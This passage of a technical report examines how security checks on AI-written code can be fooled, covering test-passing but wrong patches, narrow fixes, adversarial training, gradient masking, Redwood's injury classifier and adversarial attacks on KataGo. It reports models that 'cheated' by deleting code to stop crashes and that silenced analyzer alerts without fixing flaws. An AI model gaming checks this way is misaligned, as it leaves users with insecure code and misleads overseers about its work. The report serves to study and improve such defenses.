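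In a more extreme case, no exploit succeeded against the applications that DeepSeek wrote with the original version of FDSP, but only 2.4% of those applications worked. An exploit can't reach a server that isn't listening, so even an execution-based attacker can make broken code look safe.

### Repairs that pass the tests

Program repair tools had this problem before language models wrote much code. In 2015, Qi and colleagues found that many patches passed the tests by removing functionality. That year, Smith and colleagues also found that patches could overfit, passing the tests that guided the repair but failing others.

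Current systems still produce patches that pass their tests but are wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) discusses an audit of 877 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Running all of the developers' available tests showed that 68 were wrong. The auditors also generated new inputs and compared each patched program's behavior with that of the reference fix. This flagged 260 patches as suspicious, including 215 that the wider tests had not caught. The auditors examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and found that 22 were wrong, 4 were right and 51 remained uncertain, so finding a difference in behavior does not always settle which behavior is correct.

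Security repair has a clearer target, since the patched program must stop a known attack. *SoK* (2025), a survey of repair tools, describes two ways to test a patch by running the program. Some tools rerun the original exploit, often with ordinary tests. Others also compare the program's behavior before and after the patch on many inputs to detect unwanted changes.

Meta (2025) combined several of these checks in AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of C and C++ flaws that fuzzers had found. It tests patches with further fuzzing and comparisons of the program's behavior. Meta's developers, quoted by Hasnain in *Introducing AutoPatchBench*, said this was necessary because models sometimes "cheated" by changing or removing code to stop the crash without fixing its cause.

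The American defense research agency DARPA tested fully automatic repair on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in 2025, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition. The finalists' systems searched real open-source C and Java projects into which DARPA had inserted flaws. For each flaw, a team could submit a patch and an input that triggered the flaw.

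DARPA reports that the finalists found 54 of the inserted flaws and patched 43. Cybersecurity Dive puts the number of inserted flaws at 70, so the finalists found 77% and patched 61%. In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37% and 25%, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The finalists also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not inserted and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. These totals show rapid progress in producing patches, but they don't show how many patches would withstand a new attack on the same flaw.

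*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter check. When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test that specifies how the program should now behave. The researchers collected 209 such cases and ran three repair systems on them, each with two language models. The systems produced 2,952 patches that stopped the known exploit and passed the project's existing tests, but 1,250 of these (42%) failed the developers' new tests.

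One of the failures involved PHP. The call `range(9.9, '0')` should produce a list that counts down from 9.9 in steps of one, but it crashed the interpreter. The automatic patch stopped the crash by rejecting the call with an error message. This blocked the attack but violated PHP's specification.

A patch can fail one of the new tests and still be as secure as the developers' fix, because some tests require the exact output or error message that the developers chose. Passing doesn't prove that a patch is good, either. When the researchers read the 1,702 patches that passed everything, they judged 74% equivalent to the developers' fix, but 10% had merely worked around a check.

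### Fixes that are too narrow

A patch can also preserve every function and still block only the attack the tool tried. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch may block every replayed exploit and pass every test while the program can still reach the same defect by another path. *PatchBench* (2026) therefore tests patches with variants of the original exploit as well as harmless inputs.

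*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) measured how common such narrow fixes are. One language-model agent writes an exploit for a known vulnerability, and another patches the program until that exploit fails. The first agent then attacks the patched program. In 41 of 101 runs, it found another exploit for the same vulnerability. The success rate did not fall in later rounds, although few runs got that far. The system rejected exact repeats but did not check whether each new exploit used a different route, so the rate of distinct attacks could be lower.

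Human programmers write narrow fixes too. The Java library plexus-utils once allowed a malicious archive to write files outside the folder where the user was unpacking it. In 2016 the developers added a check that each file's path began with the folder's path. If the folder was `/tmp/x/target`, the check blocked `/tmp/x/escape.txt` but allowed `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which begins with the same characters but lies in a different folder. The developers corrected the check more than nine years later.

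Iranmanesh and colleagues graded the final patches using exploits they wrote by hand, which neither agent saw. They compared the full process with a single repair attempt based on a description of the flaw, without any exploit. The figures are averages over the vulnerabilities.

| Held-out exploits | Blocked after a single attempt | Blocked after repeated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Those that the official fix also blocks | 78.1% | 84.7% |
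| Those that still work after the official fix | 42.1% | 62.5% |

Most of both gains came from attacking the patched program again. Having one working exploit to test against accounted for less than half of each, and that part could be chance. But for exploits that the official fix blocks, the two approaches scored the same on 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities. The full process also cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45.

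The patching agent could have won more easily by deleting the exploit, and the attacking agent by weakening the program, so P2Patch restores any protected file that either agent changes. It also gives no credit for a run that times out or fails to build, whereas FALCON's reward gives full security credit when the evidence is missing. Using a rule like P2Patch's in training would reduce the model's reward for writing code that the attacker cannot run, but it could also penalize sound programs when an attack fails for unrelated reasons.

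The official fixes were also an imperfect standard. For 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities, at least one handwritten exploit still worked after the fix. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps.

### Which failures a functional test catches

In these studies, code that passes a security check but is still bad has usually lost part of its function, kept a flaw the checker cannot detect, or blocked only the attack the checker tried. Each problem requires a different second examiner.

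Functional tests detect lost functionality only if they exercise the missing part. PHP has about 18,700 tests, and none of them exposed the patch that broke `range`. A typical training task has far fewer tests. SecCoderX's limits on how much shorter a program may get are an easier substitute, but they would not detect the loss of a feature that takes up only a few lines.

Functional tests generally don't catch a missed flaw or a narrow fix. To find a missed flaw, the second examiner has to detect something the first does not. The attacker can already detect the weakness behind a narrow fix, but it needs new inputs, preferably ones designed against the changed program.

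Lunghi and colleagues' records give a rough idea of how much bad code would remain after functional testing. They classified what happened each time a type of alert interrupted a program during Steering. In both "repaired" and "silenced" cases, the alert was gone and the program worked, but only the repaired programs were secure. The table omits cases where the alert remained or the original program was secure or broken.

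| Model | Repaired | Silenced | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1 | 9 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 20 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 64 | 28 | 32 |

Functional tests would remove the broken programs. Of the rest, 90% were still insecure for the smaller Qwen model, 57% for the larger one and 30% for DeepSeek. These shares are upper limits for evasion, because they include programs where the flagged flaw is gone but an unrelated one remains. They also come from models that were responding to alerts, not being trained on them.

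The difference between the models seems to depend on whether they can carry out the repair. Replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safe one is a small local change, and unsafe XML parsing was the only type of alert for which the larger Qwen model repaired more programs than it broke. Removing `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, usually means restructuring the program around it. DeepSeek repaired 21 of 33 such cases and broke none, while the larger Qwen model repaired 2 of 63 and broke 23.

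## What adversarial training of classifiers and game players shows

Researchers trained image classifiers against automated attackers years before they tried it with code models. In this work, the attacker gives the model inputs designed to make it fail, rather than inspecting anything the model has written, and the model trains on those inputs. Some of the classifiers did very well against the attacker they trained with but failed against almost any other.

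### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network that read 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly. When a simple attack changed each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range, the network read only 6.4% correctly. Classifiers can get photographs wrong after changes too small for a person to notice.

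The simple attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). For each pixel, it calculates whether a brighter or a darker value would increase the classifier's error, and then moves the pixel in that direction by the full amount allowed:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct category, θ the classifier's weights, L the loss (a measure of the error) and ε the limit on the change to each pixel. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many smaller steps. After each step, it recalculates the gradient and reduces any pixel change larger than ε to that limit.

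Adversarial training tries to solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make. The inner part looks for the most harmful allowed change to each picture, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed pictures. If even the worst change in S causes little loss, no allowed attack can succeed.

In practice, an attack may not find the most harmful change to an input, so training uses the most harmful one it finds. A low training loss can therefore mean that the classifier resists every allowed change, or that the attack missed the harmful ones. Similarly, when an automated attacker finds no vulnerability in a program, the program may be secure or the attacker may have missed a flaw.

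Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures to check how much it might be missing. The losses it reached were all similar, so a much worse change was at least hard to find with gradients. They then trained a classifier against seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. It classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% for one trained normally. It got 50.0% right under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step version. Training against single-step FGSM with the same pixel limit gave no robustness to PGD.

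Network size also mattered. When the researchers trained very small digit classifiers against PGD, the networks learned to give the same answer for every picture, although networks of the same size could learn the task without an attacker. An attacker cannot make a constant answer worse by altering the picture, and a code model that writes empty programs would avoid attacks in the same way.

### How a model can weaken its attacker

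Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why single-step training fails. Two very different solutions give the same low training loss. In one, no allowed change to a picture causes a large error. In the other, harmful changes exist, but a single step does not find them because the gradient close to each picture is misleading. The second solution is a case of *gradient masking*, which Tramèr and colleagues compare to reward hacking.

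They tested an Inception v3 classifier that other researchers had trained against a single-step attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table compares its error rate with that of an ordinary Inception v3. Without any attack, both got 22% of the pictures wrong.

| Attack | Ordinary model | Trained against the single-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| The single-step attack used in training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
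| A small random change, then a single step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A single step calculated on a different model | 43.8% | 36.3% |

The model seemed almost fully robust to the attack used in training, but its error rate rose to 64.8% when the attack began with a small random change to the picture. This change moved the picture away from the point where the gradient was misleading. Even pictures altered to fool a different model caused more errors than the training attack did.

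Tramèr and colleagues also showed that adversarial training had weakened the attack itself, in addition to teaching the model to resist strong attacks of a familiar kind. They altered pictures using the gradients of both Inception v3 models, then tested them on a third, undefended model. That model misclassified 39.2% of the pictures made with the ordinary model and 31.1% of those made with the adversarially trained one.

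This closely resembles evasion in code. FGSM depends on information from the model it attacks, so a change in the model can make the attack fail without removing the weakness. Similarly, a static analyzer depends on how the trainee words its program, and FALCON's fixed probes depend on where the program reads its data.

To address this, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training attacks from other models with fixed weights, so that the trainee couldn't weaken them. They then tested the trained models with several attacks computed on models not used in training. In the worst case, these attacks fooled the single-step-trained Inception v3 on 40.8% of pictures and the version trained with outside attacks on 34.0%. Adding another outside model lowered the rate only to 33.4%, so they attribute most of the benefit to separating the attacker from the trainee and little to variety.

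The remedy did not make the model robust to attacks calculated on the model itself. Multi-step attacks and the attack with a random first step still worked about as well as before. A 2017 competition scored defenses on average accuracy, which can hide an attack that nearly always succeeds. The winning entry used a new denoising technique and scored 95.3%, but its accuracy was as low as 11.8% against some of the submitted attacks. Another entry, which altered pictures at random before passing them to Tramèr and colleagues' public model, never fell below 53.6%.

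### Catastrophic overfitting

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) shows that training against a single-step attack can make a classifier almost as robust as training against a strong attacker that needs more compute, if the single-step attack starts from a random point within the allowed range. Until then, only the strong attacker had seemed to work. The paper's CIFAR-10 results, with changes limited to 8 brightness levels, show that the method is sensitive to small details.

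| Attack used in training | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under a 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single step of 8 from the original picture | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Single step of 8 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Single step of 10 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Single step of 16 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues suggest that the two failures have the same cause. A step of 8 from the original picture changes each pixel by exactly 8 levels up or down, or not at all. A step of 16 from a random start also pushes every pixel to the limit. The model learns to resist those extreme values but remains vulnerable to intermediate ones. Consistent with this, the 50-step attack used more intermediate values against a model that had failed. With a random start and a moderate step, the training attacks cover the whole range.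 Wong and colleagues conclude that the attacker used in training can be weak as long as its examples span everything an attacker may do, but the one used for testing should be strong.

They named the failure *catastrophic overfitting* because it happens suddenly. A model may stay reasonably robust for many passes through the data, then lose all resistance to PGD within a couple more while getting better at resisting FGSM. A five-step attack on one small batch of images could detect the collapse. Stopping training at that point preserved 39% to 40% accuracy under attack, although accuracy on unaltered images was only about 71%.

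Catastrophic overfitting remains a problem. The *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls it a central obstacle to fast adversarial training, and *SORA* (2026) lists many attempted remedies, including more random noise and step sizes that adjust during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) observes that the failure has reappeared in a new form after each fix.

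Pan saved the model at short intervals to see what happens during a collapse. In one run, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11% within 100 training batches, while accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average of recent versions to the collapsed model. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. The training objective therefore did almost nothing to push the model back toward robustness.

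During the collapse, accuracy under a weak three-step attack rose to 86%, so a developer who used that attack as a held-out test would have wrongly concluded that the model was becoming more robust. A second attacker that is similar to the first and only slightly stronger may miss the same weaknesses, as two static analyzers might.

Pan's remedy replaces the model's weights with a running average of recent weights when accuracy under the ten-step attack drops too far below its best level. Without the remedy, half of the CIFAR-10 runs with Pan's base method collapsed. With it, none did, and the final models got about 50% right under AutoAttack, a separate and stronger set of attacks. The separate test matters because the ten-step attack had influenced which weights were kept. The remedy fails with plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the model.

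Researchers still disagree about the mechanism behind the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, in which a particular pattern in the input triggers a learned response. On this account, the model recognizes the marks that the training attack leaves on a picture. Training with multi-step attacks does not fully prevent masking either, according to *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019), which reports the same kind of false solution in models trained this way.

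### Defenses that only looked robust

Models can learn to mask their gradients, and people can also build defenses that mask them by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that had seemed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits on attackers that each defense's developers had set.

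Some of the defenses first passed each picture through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient. Since the cleaned picture looks much like the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the step normally but ignored it when they calculated the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide an attack. Against defenses that altered each picture at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations. The defenses had kept standard attacks from getting a useful gradient, but the underlying classifier was still vulnerable.

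Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defenses that did not depend on this effect, and it still got 47% right on CIFAR-10. This was the best result that Athalye and colleagues found for any CIFAR-10 defense at that limit. The *FastAT Benchmark* describes adversarial training as one of the most reliable defenses against adversarial examples, but "reliable" here means that the measured robustness is real, even though the model still fails more than half the time.

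The study also lists signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason, such as a single-step attack beating a multi-step one, or an attack sometimes failing even with no limit on its changes. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness, although some defenses mask their gradients without showing the signs.

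### Attacks that training did not include

Even a model that truly resists every change in S may fail when the attacker does something outside S. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines this case as one where the attacker at test time can make every change the training attacker could, and others as well. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier illustrates the simplest version. It resisted changes up to the size used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply when the changes were slightly larger.

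An attacker can also alter a picture in a different way. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a test that included four new types of attack and found that the defenses of the time gave "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". Pan's 2026 results for CIFAR-10 still concern changes of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, so they don't show whether newer training methods carry over any better to other types of attack.

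For code, the closest equivalent of S is the list of weaknesses that the attacker can recognize. A model trained with FALCON's reward might avoid every weakness on that list and still write code with timing flaws. The results of *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* suggest that training can also help with weakness types missing from the data, but the evaluation used the same analyzers that had shaped the data.

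### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the nonprofit Redwood Research, tried adversarial training on a task with no mathematical definition of an allowed attack. The researchers trained a text classifier to filter the output of a story-writing model. The classifier read a short passage and a proposed next sentence, and had to reject any sentence that introduced a physical injury. This resembles using a learned detector to filter generated code.

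Contractors first wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier accepted. In the second round, GPT-3 paraphrased these passages. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier on the new examples after each round.

The finished classifier was harder to fool. Contractors using the tool took 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13 with the original classifier. Without the tool they took 44 minutes, up from 20. But in a test on 100,033 ordinary passages, the original and finished classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 that were injurious. The original miss rate was so low that the test could hardly have shown an improvement. It was low largely because the researchers had set the threshold so strictly that every version rejected about a quarter of the safe passages.

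Four months later, Redwood Research published a much less favorable assessment of its own project. One researcher had used the tool for about 40 minutes and written a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, which was low enough to pass. The contractors' examples had mostly been borderline or indirect, because they were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the text. The training data therefore contained few of the worst failures.

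The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing "telltale signs" of the contractors' examples. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples. More frequent updates might have defeated those tricks and forced the contractors to find others. The team did not test this explanation. It also noted that the classifier was small and had failed to fit its own adversarial examples at an ordinary threshold, so a larger model might have learned more from the same data.

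A developer who retrains a learned detector on flaws it missed could run into the same problem. The detector may get better at recognizing where the examples came from without getting better at finding flaws in the trainee's code.

### New attackers against retrained Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that beat KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go. The attackers played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only to exploit it, and they lost to human amateurs. KataGo was vulnerable even though Go seems a much easier setting for robustness, since the rules limit what an attacker can do, the outcome of each game is clear, and the best programs play far better than any human.

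The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games, and KataGo played about as well as before.

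When the team repeated the attack against this version, a new attacker found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. More search makes Go programs stronger, and researchers measure it in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits, the original KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, but the new attacker won 97.3% of games against it. At ten million visits, the attacker still won 72%.

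KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version at only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different form of the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defenses. They attacked later versions of KataGo that had received more than twice as much of this practice, and a version they had put through nine rounds of attack and retraining. They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, to test whether KataGo's design was at fault. The table shows how often new attackers won. Win rates at different numbers of visits are not directly comparable,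 because the amount of search strongly affects them.

| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring attack, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
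| After nine rounds | Ring attack, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

During the nine rounds, each version of the program learned to beat the attacker from the round before, usually in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also beat the earlier attackers. But the separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits. Testing only against the known attackers would have made the problem look nearly solved.

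Adversarial training made attacks require more computing power but did not rule them out. That attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits and had stopped improving, whereas the original attacker had quickly learned to beat the original KataGo at high search levels. The attacker from the last round did much better, but it needed 26% as much computing power as the defended program had.

Most of the new attackers still used a ring but varied its size, its position and the stones inside it. A human player would find all the versions about equally easy to counter, but the retrained programs had learned to handle only particular rings. Tseng and colleagues point to a lack of variety in training and to the computing power needed to find attacks, which was 18 times that used for the defense. Training against a group of different opponents might help, as it did for the security reviewer in *Peer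 Pressure*. These results are for KataGo as of May 2024, and a later version may be harder to beat.

### How far the comparison with code holds

A single fix in code, such as a parameterized query, can protect against an unlimited number of inputs. Nobody has found a comparably simple change that makes an image classifier resist all small alterations to a picture. The nearest parallel in these experiments is the rule about passing in Go, which completely ended one type of attack with almost no harm to KataGo's play. If a code model learns to use a fix like the parameterized query wherever it applies, new attacks of the type it blocks should fail too.

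However, training does not necessarily favor the general fix. Suppose an attacker tests for SQL injection only with strings that contain a quotation mark. A program that strips out quotation marks and one that uses a parameterized query would both pass, but the first is still open to injection through a numeric field, where the attack needs no quotation mark. If the attacker also tried numeric fields, only the parameterized query would pass. Similarly, Wong and colleagues found with the random start that an attacker that used little compute was enough once its attacks covered the whole range. For code, covering the range of attacks may therefore be more useful than making any one attack more sophisticated.

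Many flaws have no such general fix. For example, the first path check in plexus-utils blocked one kind of malicious path but not another. A model that learns to write checks like that may have the same problem as the Go programs, which could counter every ring they had practiced against but lost to new ones.

The space of attacks is also much harder to define for code. Mądry and colleagues could state exactly which changes to a picture counted as attacks, and 20-step PGD was an obvious way to make FGSM stronger. A program's attacker can choose inputs of any length, send them in any order, measure response times or exploit another part of the system. No formula covers all these possibilities, and a static analyzer has no setting comparable to PGD's step count. Even with a precisely defined set of attacks, CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with the best fast methods are wrong about half the time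 under attack. That figure doesn't predict how often trained code models will write flawed programs, but it is a reason not to expect complete security from a longer training run.

The training signal also differs. In adversarial training, the classifier is given the correct category for every altered picture, whereas a code model trained with a reward is told only that its program failed and has to arrive at a repair without being shown one. This makes genuine improvement harder. But the code model's attacker doesn't compute its attacks from the model's gradients, so the kind of masking that defeated FGSM can't occur.

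The Go experiments suggest testing each finished model against a new attacker, which studies of security rewards for code have mostly not done. Those studies graded their finished models with existing benchmarks, analyzers or judge models. Wang's and Tseng's teams trained a new attacker against each finished Go program, and the remaining weaknesses appeared only then. Among the code studies, P2Patch came closest to this test, since one agent attacked each patched program again. To test a trained code model this way, researchers would give a new attacker time to study the model's programs and look for a flaw that recurs across many tasks.

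## What fuzzing shows about an attacker that stops finding flaws

A new attacker may study a trained model's programs and find no flaws. Software testers have long had to interpret such results, because a fuzzer usually finds many flaws early and few later. The first fuzzers fed programs random text. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) recounts tests from the early 1990s in which more than 24% of 88 programs crashed.

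### How a coverage-guided fuzzer searches

Most current fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches, and use this to choose what to try next. The search repeats four steps, often hundreds or thousands of times a second:

1. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection, which usually starts with a few sample files.
2. It changes the input at random, for example by flipping a bit or deleting a byte.
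3. It runs the program on the new input. Extra instructions in the program record which branches ran, and others, called sanitizers, stop the program at memory errors that might otherwise pass unnoticed.
4. It reports any crash. If the input reached a new branch, or ran a known branch noticeably more often, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it throws the input away.

Step 4 makes the search much faster than random guessing. Suppose a program continues only if a file begins with four particular bytes. A random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input and has to guess only the next byte, which has 256 possible values.

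Discovery still slows down because the fuzzer finds common behaviors first, so more and more of its new inputs repeat something it has already tried. Some code also stays out of reach. *Beyond the Coverage Plateau* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2023) studied what blocks fuzzers and found that 61.7% of the obstacles came from the test driver, the small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test.

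### What a plateau looks like

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library used in many browsers. A "path" here is roughly a distinct route through the program.

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths found | Paths that only one input took | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | 447 | 0 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | 95 | 0 |
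| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | not given | 0 |

The second 12 hours added only about 150 paths. A person watching the screen could easily have missed the slowdown, because AFL displays the time since it last found a new path. That time was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, even though AFL was by then finding new paths about a tenth as often.

The same pattern appears across many projects in OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that has fuzzed open-source software since 2016. The service builds each project about once a day and fuzzes it in a session that lasts around ten minutes by default. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analyzes about 1.12 million of these sessions from 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The share fell to 4.9% by the 26th session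 and then stayed around 2.2%, even after thousands of sessions.

Many of the later finds were probably new bugs rather than old ones that the fuzzer had finally reached. Code coverage had changed in about 80% of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 39% of the rest. It had often gone down, which suggests that developers had just added code. An earlier study that Kato and colleagues cite found that 77% of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found were recent. The plateau may therefore be even flatter on code that nobody changes.

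### Estimating the chance of another find

Böhme noticed that ecologists have a similar problem. A biologist who traps insects in a rainforest wants to know how many species the traps have missed. In fuzzing, each input is a trapped insect and each program behavior, such as a path or a crash, is a species.

The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next input shows a behavior no earlier input has shown:

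U ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs so far, and f₁ is the number whose behavior has appeared exactly once. The fuzzer nearly missed the behaviors it saw only once, so if there are many of them, it has probably missed others. After 24 hours on libjpeg-turbo, U was 95 / 124.8 million, or about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer could expect a new path once every 1.3 million inputs, or about every 15 minutes.

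If no input has crashed the program so far, any crash would be a new behavior. As *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, the estimate is then also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error, which testers call the *residual risk*.

A simpler limit uses only the fact that nothing has crashed. If each input has a chance p of causing a crash, then n independent inputs all fail to do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

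p ≈ 3 / n

If the chance of a crash per input were above about 0.024 in a million, the fuzzer would have had more than a 95% chance of at least one crash in its 124.8 million inputs. This limit is about 30 times lower than the Good–Turing figure, which counts every new path as a possible crash.

Even a probability this small matters because the fuzzer tries so many inputs. If p were right at the limit, another day of fuzzing at the same speed would have a 95% chance of causing a crash, so a day without a crash can't rule out such a flaw.

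With few inputs, the limit is too loose to be useful. FALCON usually runs five to ten probes per function. If these were random draws, ten failed probes would be compatible with a 26% chance that the next one succeeds. (The approximation 3/n is accurate only for larger n, and here gives 30%.) The figure doesn't apply directly because FALCON aims its probes at likely weaknesses, but ten failed probes are still little evidence that a function is secure.

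### How adaptation breaks the estimates

Both formulas assume that every input is drawn independently from the same distribution and that the program does not change. They cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate and failures that its checks can detect. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) makes the related point that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach, however long it runs.

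A coverage-guided fuzzer violates the first assumption, because each input it keeps changes what it tries next. After ten minutes of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's extrapolation predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the true figure was 83.3%. After 24 hours, the formula for undiscovered paths gave an estimate of about 107, but AFL found roughly 300 more in the next six days.

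In greybox fuzzing, the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search, so estimators built for purely random fuzzing substantially understate the residual risk. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz call this *adaptive bias* in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). A tester who relies on these estimators might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

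*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that Good–Turing can also overstate the risk when the distribution is fixed and testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. In the paper's example, the hundredth input enters a rarely used part of the program and runs about a thousand new pieces of code. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code no other input reached, which gives 3 out of 100. On real programs, the typical error of their method was a fifth of Good–Turing's.

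Training a code model breaks the assumptions more seriously, because the programs change too. Suppose an attacker checks 1,000 programs from a finished model and flags none. If the tasks stay the same, the attacker would probably flag less than 0.3% of the model's programs. The share that is actually flawed could be much higher. In the sample that Dai and colleagues checked by hand, CodeQL caught only 2 of 21 flawed programs, and at that rate 0.3% flagged would mean about 3% flawed. If the 1,000 programs come from a training run instead, many versions of the model wrote them, so the 0.3% limit doesn't apply to any particular version.

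Training also undermines the reasoning behind the Good–Turing estimate. In ordinary fuzzing, rare finds are a clue to how much remains undiscovered. But a reward penalizes every type of flaw that the attacker flags, including the rare ones. These could disappear from the trainee's code, making the estimate fall toward zero, while the flaws that the attacker can't detect remain as common as before. When the fuzzer adapts, future finds become more likely than the past suggests, but when the trainee adapts, they become less likely, whether or not its code is getting safer.

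Freezing the trainee and drawing new programs from it would restore the fixed distribution, but it would not help with flaws the attacker cannot find.

### The exponential cost of further flaws

Running the same fuzzer on more computers is an expensive way to end a plateau. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analyzed more than four years of computing time from the popular fuzzers AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that each additional flaw within a fixed time required exponentially more machines. If doubling the machines exposes one more flaw, exposing two more takes four times the original number, and three more takes eight times.

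Finding the same flaws faster takes comparatively little extra computation. On a set of 25 programs with known flaws, one machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to find the flaws that 512 machines would find in under a minute.

Böhme and Falk attribute the difference to some flaws being harder to find than others. If one input in 1,000 triggers the easiest flaw, one in 2,000 the next, one in 4,000 the one after that, and so on, each flaw takes about twice as many inputs to find as the one before. The rule would not hold if all the flaws were equally hard to find or if only one were left.

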